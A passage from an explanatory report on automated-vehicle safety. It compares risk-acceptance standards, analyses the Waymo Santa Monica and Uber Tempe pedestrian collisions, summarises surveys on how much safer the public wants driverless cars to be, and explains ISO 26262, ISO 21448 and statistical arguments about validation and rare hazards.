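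Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 names a careful and competent human driver as the comparison, which excludes drunk and distracted drivers. This standard also shifts attention from crash totals to what a good driver would have done in the same situation.

The standards disagree on fairly ordinary cases:

| Case | Positive risk balance | No unreasonable risk | As low as reasonably practicable | Careful and competent driver |
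|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer injuries than average, but worse than a sober driver | Pass | Unclear | Fail if affordable improvements remain | Fail |
| Injuries halve, pedestrian injuries rise by 50% | Pass | Probably fail | Fail if there is an affordable fix | Fail if a good driver would have avoided the extra injuries |
| 80% fewer injuries, but the car passes stopped school buses | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
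| Thirty hazards, each acceptable alone, that add up to more injuries than human drivers cause | Fail | Pass, if nobody adds them up | Pass if no affordable improvement remains | Probably fail |

Positive risk balance is the only one of the four criteria that a company can check largely by counting crashes, which helps explain its popularity. The other three need someone to judge what society accepts, what a safety measure is worth or what a good driver does, and such judgements can easily favour whoever makes them.

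Koopman and Widen define an acceptably safe system as one that meets a set of constraints, rather than one that minimises a single measure of risk. A positive risk balance could be one constraint, alongside limits on the risk to any group, obedience to traffic law and a duty to keep out of the way of fire engines. This handles the school-bus and pedestrian cases well, but the definition doesn't specify who chooses the constraints or how to settle conflicts between them. With enough constraints, any affected group could block a car that would save many lives. The proposal is still an improvement on a single average, because developers would have to state in advance which harms they won't accept even in exchange for lower overall risk.

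### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto a street with a 25 mph limit, where the girl was crossing mid-block. NHTSA (2026) adds that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, towards the school. Waymo reported minor injuries.

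In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the difference is important, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

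The comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared, presumably with the human also starting at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going slower. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* raises this objection and attributes it to regulators. NHTSA's notice is broader and doesn't mention 17 mph. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present. It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones.

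The starting speed matters a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking that took the car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped it completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

If the Waymo had been going about 1 mph slower, it could have stopped just short of the child. A human reacts more slowly, so would have needed to be going slower still. If the Waymo braked at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, after a delay of a quarter of a second, Waymo's figures imply that the attentive human driver in its comparison takes about half a second to start braking. That driver would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. Other plausible values for the braking and the delay change that speed by roughly 1 mph. The calculation ignores the child's movement and treats Waymo's rounded speeds as exact, so it is only a guide. It suggests that a driver with ordinary reactions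 who had slowed to 13 mph on seeing the children and the double-parked cars would have done better than the Waymo.

It is debatable whether a good driver would have slowed that much. The car was well below the limit, and in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an academic defends Waymo on the grounds that its cars keep to speed limits when many people don't. Many human drivers would have driven down that street faster and hit the child harder.

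The four standards lead to different judgments here too. Under positive risk balance, this is one minor injury in a record far better than that of human drivers, and Waymo's comparison with a human counts in its favor. Under the careful-driver standard, the collision may count against Waymo, and Waymo's model can't resolve the question because it starts too late. The case for slowing down seems clearest under the principle of reasonable practicability, since driving 200 yards at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about seven seconds longer, a trivial delay on a street full of children at drop-off time. Under the unreasonable-risk standard, a single collision is little evidence either way, but the judgment would be much harsher if Waymo's cars routinely pass schools at drop-off time without slowing for hidden children.

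### How much safety people say they want

Public opinion doesn't determine what is right, but it affects how likely a backlash is. Researchers have measured it in two main ways.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China without asking directly how much safer the cars should be. One group rated the risks of human driving and the other rated the risks of self-driving cars, using statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes". The researchers calculated what share of each group found each level of risk easy to accept or fully acceptable, fitted a curve to each group's answers, and compared the risks that the same share would accept. People accepted self-driving cars only at a quarter to a fifth of the fatality risk they accepted from human drivers. Insurance Journal (2018) reports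 that the researchers called this level only "tolerable". They set the "broadly acceptable" level at a hundredth of present traffic risk, which is about the risk of trains and airliners.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries. The figures show how many times safer self-driving cars had to be for equal acceptance:

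| Outcome | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The ratios are more believable than the absolute levels of risk that respondents said they would accept. Half the Korean respondents would accept human driving only if the fatality risk were no higher than about 1 in 100,000 a year, but the real risk was more than eight times as high. In China, the real risk was about 90 times the level half the respondents would accept. Taken literally, these answers imply that human driving is too dangerous to allow, yet people in both countries still use cars.

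*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports a nationally representative survey of Americans with 1,745 usable responses. Half the participants gave the minimum safety they would require of a self-driving ride-hailing car, and the other half did so for a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and those who rated their own driving highest required the most safety from self-driving cars.

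That self-rating could be accurate. If a few terrible drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people are safer than the average, as the sober drivers were in the earlier example. A second survey of 896 people ruled out this explanation by using percentiles, since only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. At all but the lowest levels of safety, people were also less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human.

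In a third study, the researchers told half of the 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants' average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human driver. Inflated confidence therefore seems to explain only part of the demand for safer self-driving cars. Lower trust in the machine may explain more, and Liu and colleagues found evidence for this among 292 Chinese students who compared a taxi driver and a self-driving car with identical safety records.

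All these answers concern hypothetical cars, and the American studies asked whether people would ride in one, not whether they would accept one driving near their children. Waymo's passengers now take well over a million driverless rides a month in California, so the reluctance of many people has evidently not lasted. But this doesn't show that they would accept cars that were only 10% safer. An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo's cars about 5.6 times as safe as its human benchmark on that measure, which is more than respondents in either country demanded for injuries. Respondents demanded the largest improvement for deaths, and nobody knows yet whether the cars meet that standard.

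## How ISO 26262 handles faults and what it assumes

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for functional safety, addresses how reliable a part such as a brake computer has to be, which a goal like "no unreasonable risk" doesn't specify. It covers only harm caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its scope statement excludes electric shock, fire and similar dangers unless such a malfunction directly causes them. The standard also excludes purely mechanical faults, so it applies to a brake computer that commands too little pressure but not to a worn brake pad.

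### From a hazard to a rating

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the method to an ordinary car's brakes for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. They first defined the "item", the system under study, to include the brake computer, its sensors and its valves, but not cruise control, which can signal the brakes to slow the car.

Next they listed the hazards by applying guide words such as "loss", "more than intended" and "not requested" to each function of the item. For braking, "loss" means the car can't slow down, and "not requested" means it brakes for no reason. Combining this with a second method, they identified nine hazards.

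They then rated each hazard in a range of driving situations, 201 in all, that differed in speed, road, traffic, pedestrians and manoeuvre. The standard has three scales:

| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the situation | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
| Controllability | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

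Exposure measures how often a car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. The rating does not depend on how likely the fault is, because the rating determines how much work engineers must do to make the fault unlikely.

The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives adding the three numbers as a shortcut for the standard's table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management. A hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any situation.

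These ratings depend heavily on judgement. For unintended acceleration in one high-speed situation, one of Becker's analysts chose C2 and another chose C3, which changed the result by one ASIL. A hazard can also get a lower ASIL because the situation is rare. The analysts rated a swerve with heavy braking at high speed as S3 and C3, but only E2 for exposure, so a possibly fatal loss of stability was rated ASIL B.

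Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as preventing any loss of braking, and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. Becker and colleagues set eight goals and then searched for everything that could violate them. They found 722 possible causes, including a wheel-speed reading that arrives late because other messages have priority. They derived 198 requirements from these causes, most of them for particular parts of the system. Finally, engineers test the system, often by fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose and checking that the car reaches a safe state in time. A reviewer can trace each test back through a requirement to the original hazard.

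### A failure to brake, with and without a driver

Suppose a driver brakes hard at medium speed in heavy traffic and the brakes don't respond. Becker and colleagues rated this S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D, the highest rating. Removing the driver can't raise the rating, because it already reflects how little a driver can do without brakes.

The remedy changes, though, when the car has no driver. For a serious electronic fault, one of the study's safe states turns off all the electronic brake functions and leaves only the hydraulic link from the pedal to the wheels. A human can still stop the car that way, but a driverless car has nobody to press the pedal, so the same safe state would leave it unable to brake.

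Removing the driver raises the rating of a fault that a driver could have controlled. If cruise control fails to brake for slowing traffic but the brake pedal still works, an alert driver can easily stop the car. Controllability is then C1, and with S3 and E4 as before, the total is 8, or ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the total is 10, or ASIL D.

In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found the same jump for a system that steers the car along its lane. They rated an unexpected loss of steering ASIL B with an engaged driver and ASIL D at Levels 3 to 5. Finding no clear guidance in the standard on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, they assumed C3 because such a car may have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires another system to take over.

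| Hazard | Engaged driver | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| All braking fails | D | D |
| Cruise control fails to brake, pedal works (illustration) | B | D |
| Lane centring stops without warning | B | D |
| Lane centring steers the car out of its lane | D | D |

With controllability fixed at C3, a hazard's rating depends only on its severity and exposure. On fast roads many hazards will be ASIL D, so the rating is of little help to engineers deciding which hazards to focus on.

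But a driverless vehicle doesn't always get C3, because people nearby can also avoid harm. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) covers a vehicle that follows roadworks along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. Obstacle detection needed no ASIL because people could generally get out of the way at that speed. That assumption is reasonable for road workers who expect the vehicle, but less so for someone lying injured on the shoulder.

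The same team at first rated keeping the vehicle out of the traffic lane as an ASIL D task for its sensors, software and steering. The engineers then limited how far the wheels could turn, so that any error would move the vehicle into the lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. Keeping to the shoulder then needed only ASIL B, and the ASIL D requirement applied to the steering limit instead. Showing that a steering limit works is far easier than showing that software always recognises lane markings.

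This worked because the vehicle moved slowly and had a narrow job. Stolte and colleagues warned that experts listing scenarios from memory could miss some, and judged conventional hazard analysis poorly suited to vehicles with a wider range of tasks. Others still use the conventional method for confined sites. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies the same procedure to a driverless depot, with separate ratings for different speeds and for areas with and without pedestrian access.

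In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose rating the car's own fallback instead of the driver's reaction. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company owned by Daimler Truck. They would measure how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup and reach a safe stop before the fault causes harm. They separate what the fallback is designed to do from what tests show it can do in a given place, since a plan to pull over is of little use where the shoulder is blocked. This would make claims about fallbacks easier to check. It probably wouldn't reduce the total work much, because a backup that lowers the main system's rating has to be very reliable itself, as the steering limit on the German vehicle had to be.

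### Failure rates for hardware, procedures for software

For ASIL D, the standard sets three numerical targets for hardware:

- Random hardware failures should violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation.
- At most 1% of the relevant hardware's failure rate may come from faults that could violate the goal on their own, with no safety mechanism to control them.
- At most 10% of the remaining failure rate may come from latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous.

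At 25 miles per hour, 100 million hours of driving covers 2.5 billion miles, far more than a developer could drive before launch, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual components, which they can estimate from large numbers of similar parts.

An invented example shows what the second and third targets guard against. Suppose a car has two brake computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and the car needs one minute to stop after the first failure. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail within that minute about once in 300 billion hours, far less often than the limit allows. But if one failure in 100 disables both, perhaps through a shared power supply, the car loses its brakes once in 10 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. Hidden faults can also push the failure rate above the limit. If the car checks its backup computer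 only every 1,000 hours, the backup will be dead about 0.5% of the time, and the car will lose both computers about once in 20 million hours.

The standard doesn't count a fault as latent if the driver would notice it, for example because the brake pedal feels odd. In a driverless car, the electronics have to detect those faults too.

Software has no equivalent failure rate, because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. How often that happens depends on what the car encounters on the road, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish rates this low. The standard therefore prescribes how to write and check software, with stricter procedures at higher ASILs. For example, it highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps essential functions running after a fault, at ASILs C and D, but independent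 parallel redundancy only at D.

Good procedures surely prevent many errors, but nobody can say how many remain. Software developed to ASIL D has followed a demanding process, but that process does not establish a failure rate, such as one failure in 100 million hours.

### When nothing has broken

In ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, which presupposes that the system has an intended behaviour. Koopman and Widen point out that this implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

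Waymo's school-bus fault fits ISO 26262's idea of a malfunction fairly well, since the cars were supposed to stay stopped and an update made them drive on. The construction-zone errors fit less well, because Waymo reported no failed part. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from systems that work as built. The boundary between the two standards depends on how fully someone has specified what the car should do.

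Nobody can write a full specification for learned software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) uses pedestrian recognition as its example. No set of rules completely describes what a pedestrian looks like, even though "identify pedestrians" is a clear requirement. Developers therefore train a neural network on examples, which are always incomplete. The network will have some error rate even when training goes as planned.

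Partial specifications can still help. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the software can discard any detected "pedestrian" above that height. This removes some false alarms, but it doesn't help the car find a person it has missed.

Salay and colleagues also checked whether the standard's software methods work for machine learning. The first edition, from 2011, listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. About 40% of those 34 didn't apply to learned components. One was a rule against using the same variable name for different things, which is meaningless in a network of numerical weights. Some techniques needed adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. Others worked as they were. For example, engineers can test inputs at the edge of the allowed range without knowing what is inside the software, and they can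 inject faults into a network by changing its weights.

The 40% figure gives a naming rule the same weight as a major test, so it doesn't measure how much safety is lost. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over were for the lower ASILs, which is more worrying because learned perception in a driverless car will often need the highest ASIL.

Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should specify what a method must achieve, such as making software easier to understand, and leave the choice of technique open. They also recommended using two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training data, so that a disagreement would reveal an error. This should catch some mistakes, but not a pedestrian whom both miss, and both may well fail on difficult images. They advised against encouraging "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly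 into steering commands, because retraining can completely rearrange the network's internal structure, leaving no stable units to review.

### What has changed since 2017

The standard's second edition came out in 2018. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through the software part requirement by requirement, adapts each one to networks trained on labelled examples, and adds new ones where it finds gaps. ISO has since published a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

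A third edition of ISO 26262 is under way. *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the safety company UL, forecast publication in 2027, with software requirements tailored to machine learning. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Omnex, now forecasts publication in the second quarter of 2028. It still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data and changes in a network's behaviour over time, among the gaps for the committees to close. ISO's comment period on the second working draft of the vocabulary closed in March 2026. The publication date could easily slip again. Until the new edition appears, developers have to combine the 2018 text with the newer documents.

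### Backups when nobody can take over

The standard's method still works well for faults in sensors, computers, brakes and steering, and a driverless car needs it more than an ordinary one. With a driver aboard, a system can often be fail-safe, meaning it detects a fault and moves to a safe state. Two computers that check each other are enough for this. If their results disagree, the system can't determine which computer is wrong, but both can shut down and leave the driving to the human.

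A car without a driver generally has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps its essential functions after any first fault. Brewer and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which three computers compare their outputs and the two that agree cut off the third. The remaining pair can still detect a disagreement but can't settle it by majority vote, so the car should then head for a safe stop.

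The parts that move the car need backups too, because three steering computers are of no use if they all depend on one electric motor and it fails. The developer can fit a second motor or use the brakes as a backup, since braking the wheels on one side turns the car. If enough control remains, the car can pull over. If every backup has failed, it may have to slow down and stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, which is dangerous on a freeway but better than continuing at speed without steering.

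Engineers also have to choose between identical and different backups. Identical cameras are easy to compare, but low sun can blind them all at once. A camera and a radar are less likely to fail together, but their data are harder to compare, so a fault may look like an ordinary difference between the sensors. Even a perfect voting system protects only against faults that the computers don't share. If all three computers run the same software and it misidentifies a construction zone, their outputs will match and the car will drive into it.

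## How failures without a fault are found

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

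| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Static, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
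| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object with no history of moving across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after recognising an emergency before it braked, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39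 mph.

The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how much the delay mattered. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. If it had braked at once, within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake considerably harder on that road, and doing so immediately would probably have brought the impact speed below 20 mph. If the system had predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 165 feet away, the car could have stopped within Uber's limits in about 140 feet.

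The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect. The erased histories, the delay and the weak final braking were all part of the design.

### Safeguards that were missing

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had recently gone from two operators per car to one. It seldom checked the recordings from cameras pointed at the operators, although between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

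Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so these results probably overstate the system's performance slightly.

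Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. Operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber knew about this hazard and relied on its operators to deal with it, which it trained them to do.

### The steps of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits, or functional insufficiencies, of a system that works as built. An insufficiency of specification means the developer left something out of the description of what the car should do, such as allowing for people who cross mid-block. A performance insufficiency means the system can't do something well enough, such as recognise a person pushing a bicycle. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that turns such a limit into hazardous behaviour. In the Tempe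 crash, the triggering condition was a woman walking a bicycle across several lanes at night.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that a developer following the standard first describes the system, including its operational design domain and driving policy. The developer then lists hazardous behaviours, such as braking for no reason. A behaviour needs no further work if people can generally control its consequences or if it causes no harm. For the rest, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, a limit on how much risk may remain.

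The developer next searches for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. If the estimated risk is too high, the developer changes the system or restricts its use, perhaps by keeping it off certain roads, and starts again. Otherwise testing begins. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence supports release, and after release the developer has to keep checking whether the risk estimate was right.

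The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the team has considered it and the car copes | Area 2: the team has considered it and the car may not cope |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered it, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered it and the car may not cope |

The developer tries to shrink area 2 by improving the car and area 3 by finding out what is in it. For Uber, mid-block crossings were in area 2. The software's loss of a pedestrian's track when her classification kept changing may well have been in area 3. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators after the crash that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the scenario had moved to area 1, at least for people who cross the way she did.

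*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. One common scenario in area 2 can cause more injuries than a thousand rare ones in area 3. The paper also warns against treating scenarios and triggering conditions as independent. Suppose people cross mid-block on one mile in 1,000, and a fifth of driving is in the dark. Multiplying the two gives one crossing in the dark every 5,000 miles. But if 60% of mid-block crossings happen in the dark, the car will meet one about every 1,700 miles, three times as often.

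### From acceptable risk to a test distance

ISO 21448 lists several principles that a developer may use to decide what risk is acceptable, including positive risk balance, keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, and requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. It doesn't set the level of acceptable risk itself. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how likely they may be.

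The acceptance criterion then has to become a validation target, a test result that would show that the system meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard's worked example of automatic emergency braking. In that example, the criterion is that unintended braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The zero-event bound gives the distance the system must drive without any unintended braking.

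American police record about 1.9 crashes per million miles, and about a quarter of these are rear-end crashes, or one every 2.1 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it brakes falsely no more often than that, the car must drive 6.3 million miles without braking falsely. If it brakes falsely once, it fails, and the developer can't simply extend the test, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system above 5%.

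This target is very strict, since most false braking hurts nobody. The standard therefore allows the developer to divide the accepted rate of harm by the probability that a false braking leads to harm. In the earlier plastic-bag example, the odds are 1 in 20 that a car is too close behind and 1 in 50 that it then fails to stop, so one false braking in 1,000 causes a collision. The accepted rate of false braking rises to one every 2,100 miles, and the test distance falls from 6.3 million miles to 6,300.

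Two estimated fractions cut the test driving by 99.9%, so the result is only as accurate as those fractions. If the car operates in dense traffic, where someone follows too closely in one case out of four, the test should be five times as long. Betschinske and colleagues cite Putze and others, who noted that such probabilities can depend on the system, because an automated car influences the situations it gets into. Figures from human driving may therefore be wrong for a robotaxi.

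Each hazardous behaviour needs its own target, and some allow a much smaller reduction. A car that fails to see a pedestrian at 40 mph will often cause serious harm, and nobody aboard can correct the mistake. For a whole driverless system, the same method again gives the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

### Learned components and whole vehicles

ISO has added two documents for automated driving that build on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The one on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in 2024. It treats the data used to train and test a network as something to engineer, with its own requirements. A developer has to decide which conditions the data must cover, check the labels, keep training and test data apart, and maintain the collection as roads change. For a pedestrian detector, this could mean specifying how many images should show people with bicycles,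 wheelchairs or umbrellas at night.

The developer also has to translate a safety goal for the vehicle into testable requirements for a network, which is difficult. In the Tempe crash, changes in Herzberg's label erased her track. A requirement that the network classify 99% of camera frames correctly would not limit how often one person's label changes. A better requirement would limit how long the network can lose or mislabel the same person, based on how the path prediction uses the label. Finally, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument explaining why the data, the design and the test results together show that the component is safe enough, but the developer has to choose and defend the pass marks.

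ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity for the whole automated vehicle at Levels 3 and 4, from design through testing to operation. Decisions that affect several systems need this wider view. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking made sense as a way to avoid radar interference, but someone also needed to check what protection the whole car lost as a result.

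Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that suggested Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. That amount is affordable, but the formula for validation targets would require far more. A developer who follows the draft therefore has to get most of their confidence in the system's safety from other evidence.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

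A developer can't list the contents of area 3, but can estimate how often the car will run into it. The method comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort all the encounters so far into kinds. The probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of encounters)

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and logs 2,000 hazardous encounters, an average of one every 5,000 miles. Many are familiar, such as a car reversing out of a driveway, but 80 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 80 in 2,000, or 4%, so the fleet should expect a new kind about every 125,000 miles.

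This works because 80 of the 2,000 encounters in the log are of a kind that appears only once, and each of those 80 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all encounters, the chance that encounter n + 1 is of a new kind is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen once in the first n encounters, divided by n, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when n is large.

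The Good-Turing estimate requires no assumption about how many kinds exist, but it is valid only if the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions. Finding 80 rare kinds in Phoenix is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen in Denver in winter. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

The result also depends on how engineers sort the log. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. At the worker's sign, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Engineers will miss a new kind of situation if they file both under "person next to stop sign", but they will keep finding new kinds if they separate every combination of weather, clothing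 and street.

The log also has to include encounters that the car handled badly without detecting a problem. A log of only the moments when the software was unsure could have missed many of Waymo's school-bus violations.

### The heavy tail

If engineers fixed every kind of surprise they had seen, only the unseen kinds would remain. The Good-Turing estimate gives the rate at which those would occur. How much the fixes help depends on how the surprises are distributed across kinds. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagined two cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The table uses his two cases, with counts calculated from the Poisson model.

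| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Probably none | 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Almost zero | 99% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing all kinds seen | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

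The two cars have the same record before the fixes. Afterwards, the first has almost no surprises and the second is 1% better, although the second car's engineers have made about ten times as many fixes. To halve the second car's rate this way, the fleet would have to drive 69 billion miles, which would take about 340 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare kinds of event make up a large share of the total.

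A mixture of the two cases may be more realistic, and more misleading because early gains would not continue at the same rate. Suppose half of the surprises come from common kinds and half from the tail. The first billion miles of testing and fixing would lengthen the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 2 million, but another billion would add only about 20,000 miles.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that road testing an automated car and fixing each failure might never make it acceptably safe if its failures have a heavy tail, meaning many different kinds that are each rare. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* applies this point to ISO 21448, arguing that finding enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident in the car's safety could then cost too much, even when all the evidence on known hazards favours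 release.

Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. His example also assumes that fixing one kind of hazard never helps with another. In practice, a fix that keeps an object's history when its label changes should protect people with wheelchairs and shopping carts as well as people with bicycles. A heavy tail doesn't imply a high crash rate either. A hundred thousand hazards can add up to less risk than human drivers pose, and Waymo's low injury rate suggests that this is possible on city streets. But a heavy tail does limit how much further a fleet can improve by fixing the hazards it encounters. A company can check how close it is to that limit by counting the kinds of hazard it has seen only once, though no company with a large fleet appears to publish this count.

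Fixes can also fail. Koopman points to Waymo's trouble with school buses, which persisted after a school district tried to help train the cars. He suspects that systems which learn driving as a whole are harder to correct one behaviour at a time, but says the cause is still unclear. He now expects that companies will not solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future and will depend on remote staff to handle whatever the car doesn't recognise.

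Remote assistance works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The person who responds also needs enough information and time. In the Tempe crash, the system did not correctly predict the pedestrian's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for a remote operator to help.

### Splitting the system into parts

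Since nobody can test a whole driverless car for long enough, several researchers try to calculate its residual risk from smaller pieces that are easier to test. A method in ISO 21448 separates how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the system fails when it does:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × chance of failure per trigger

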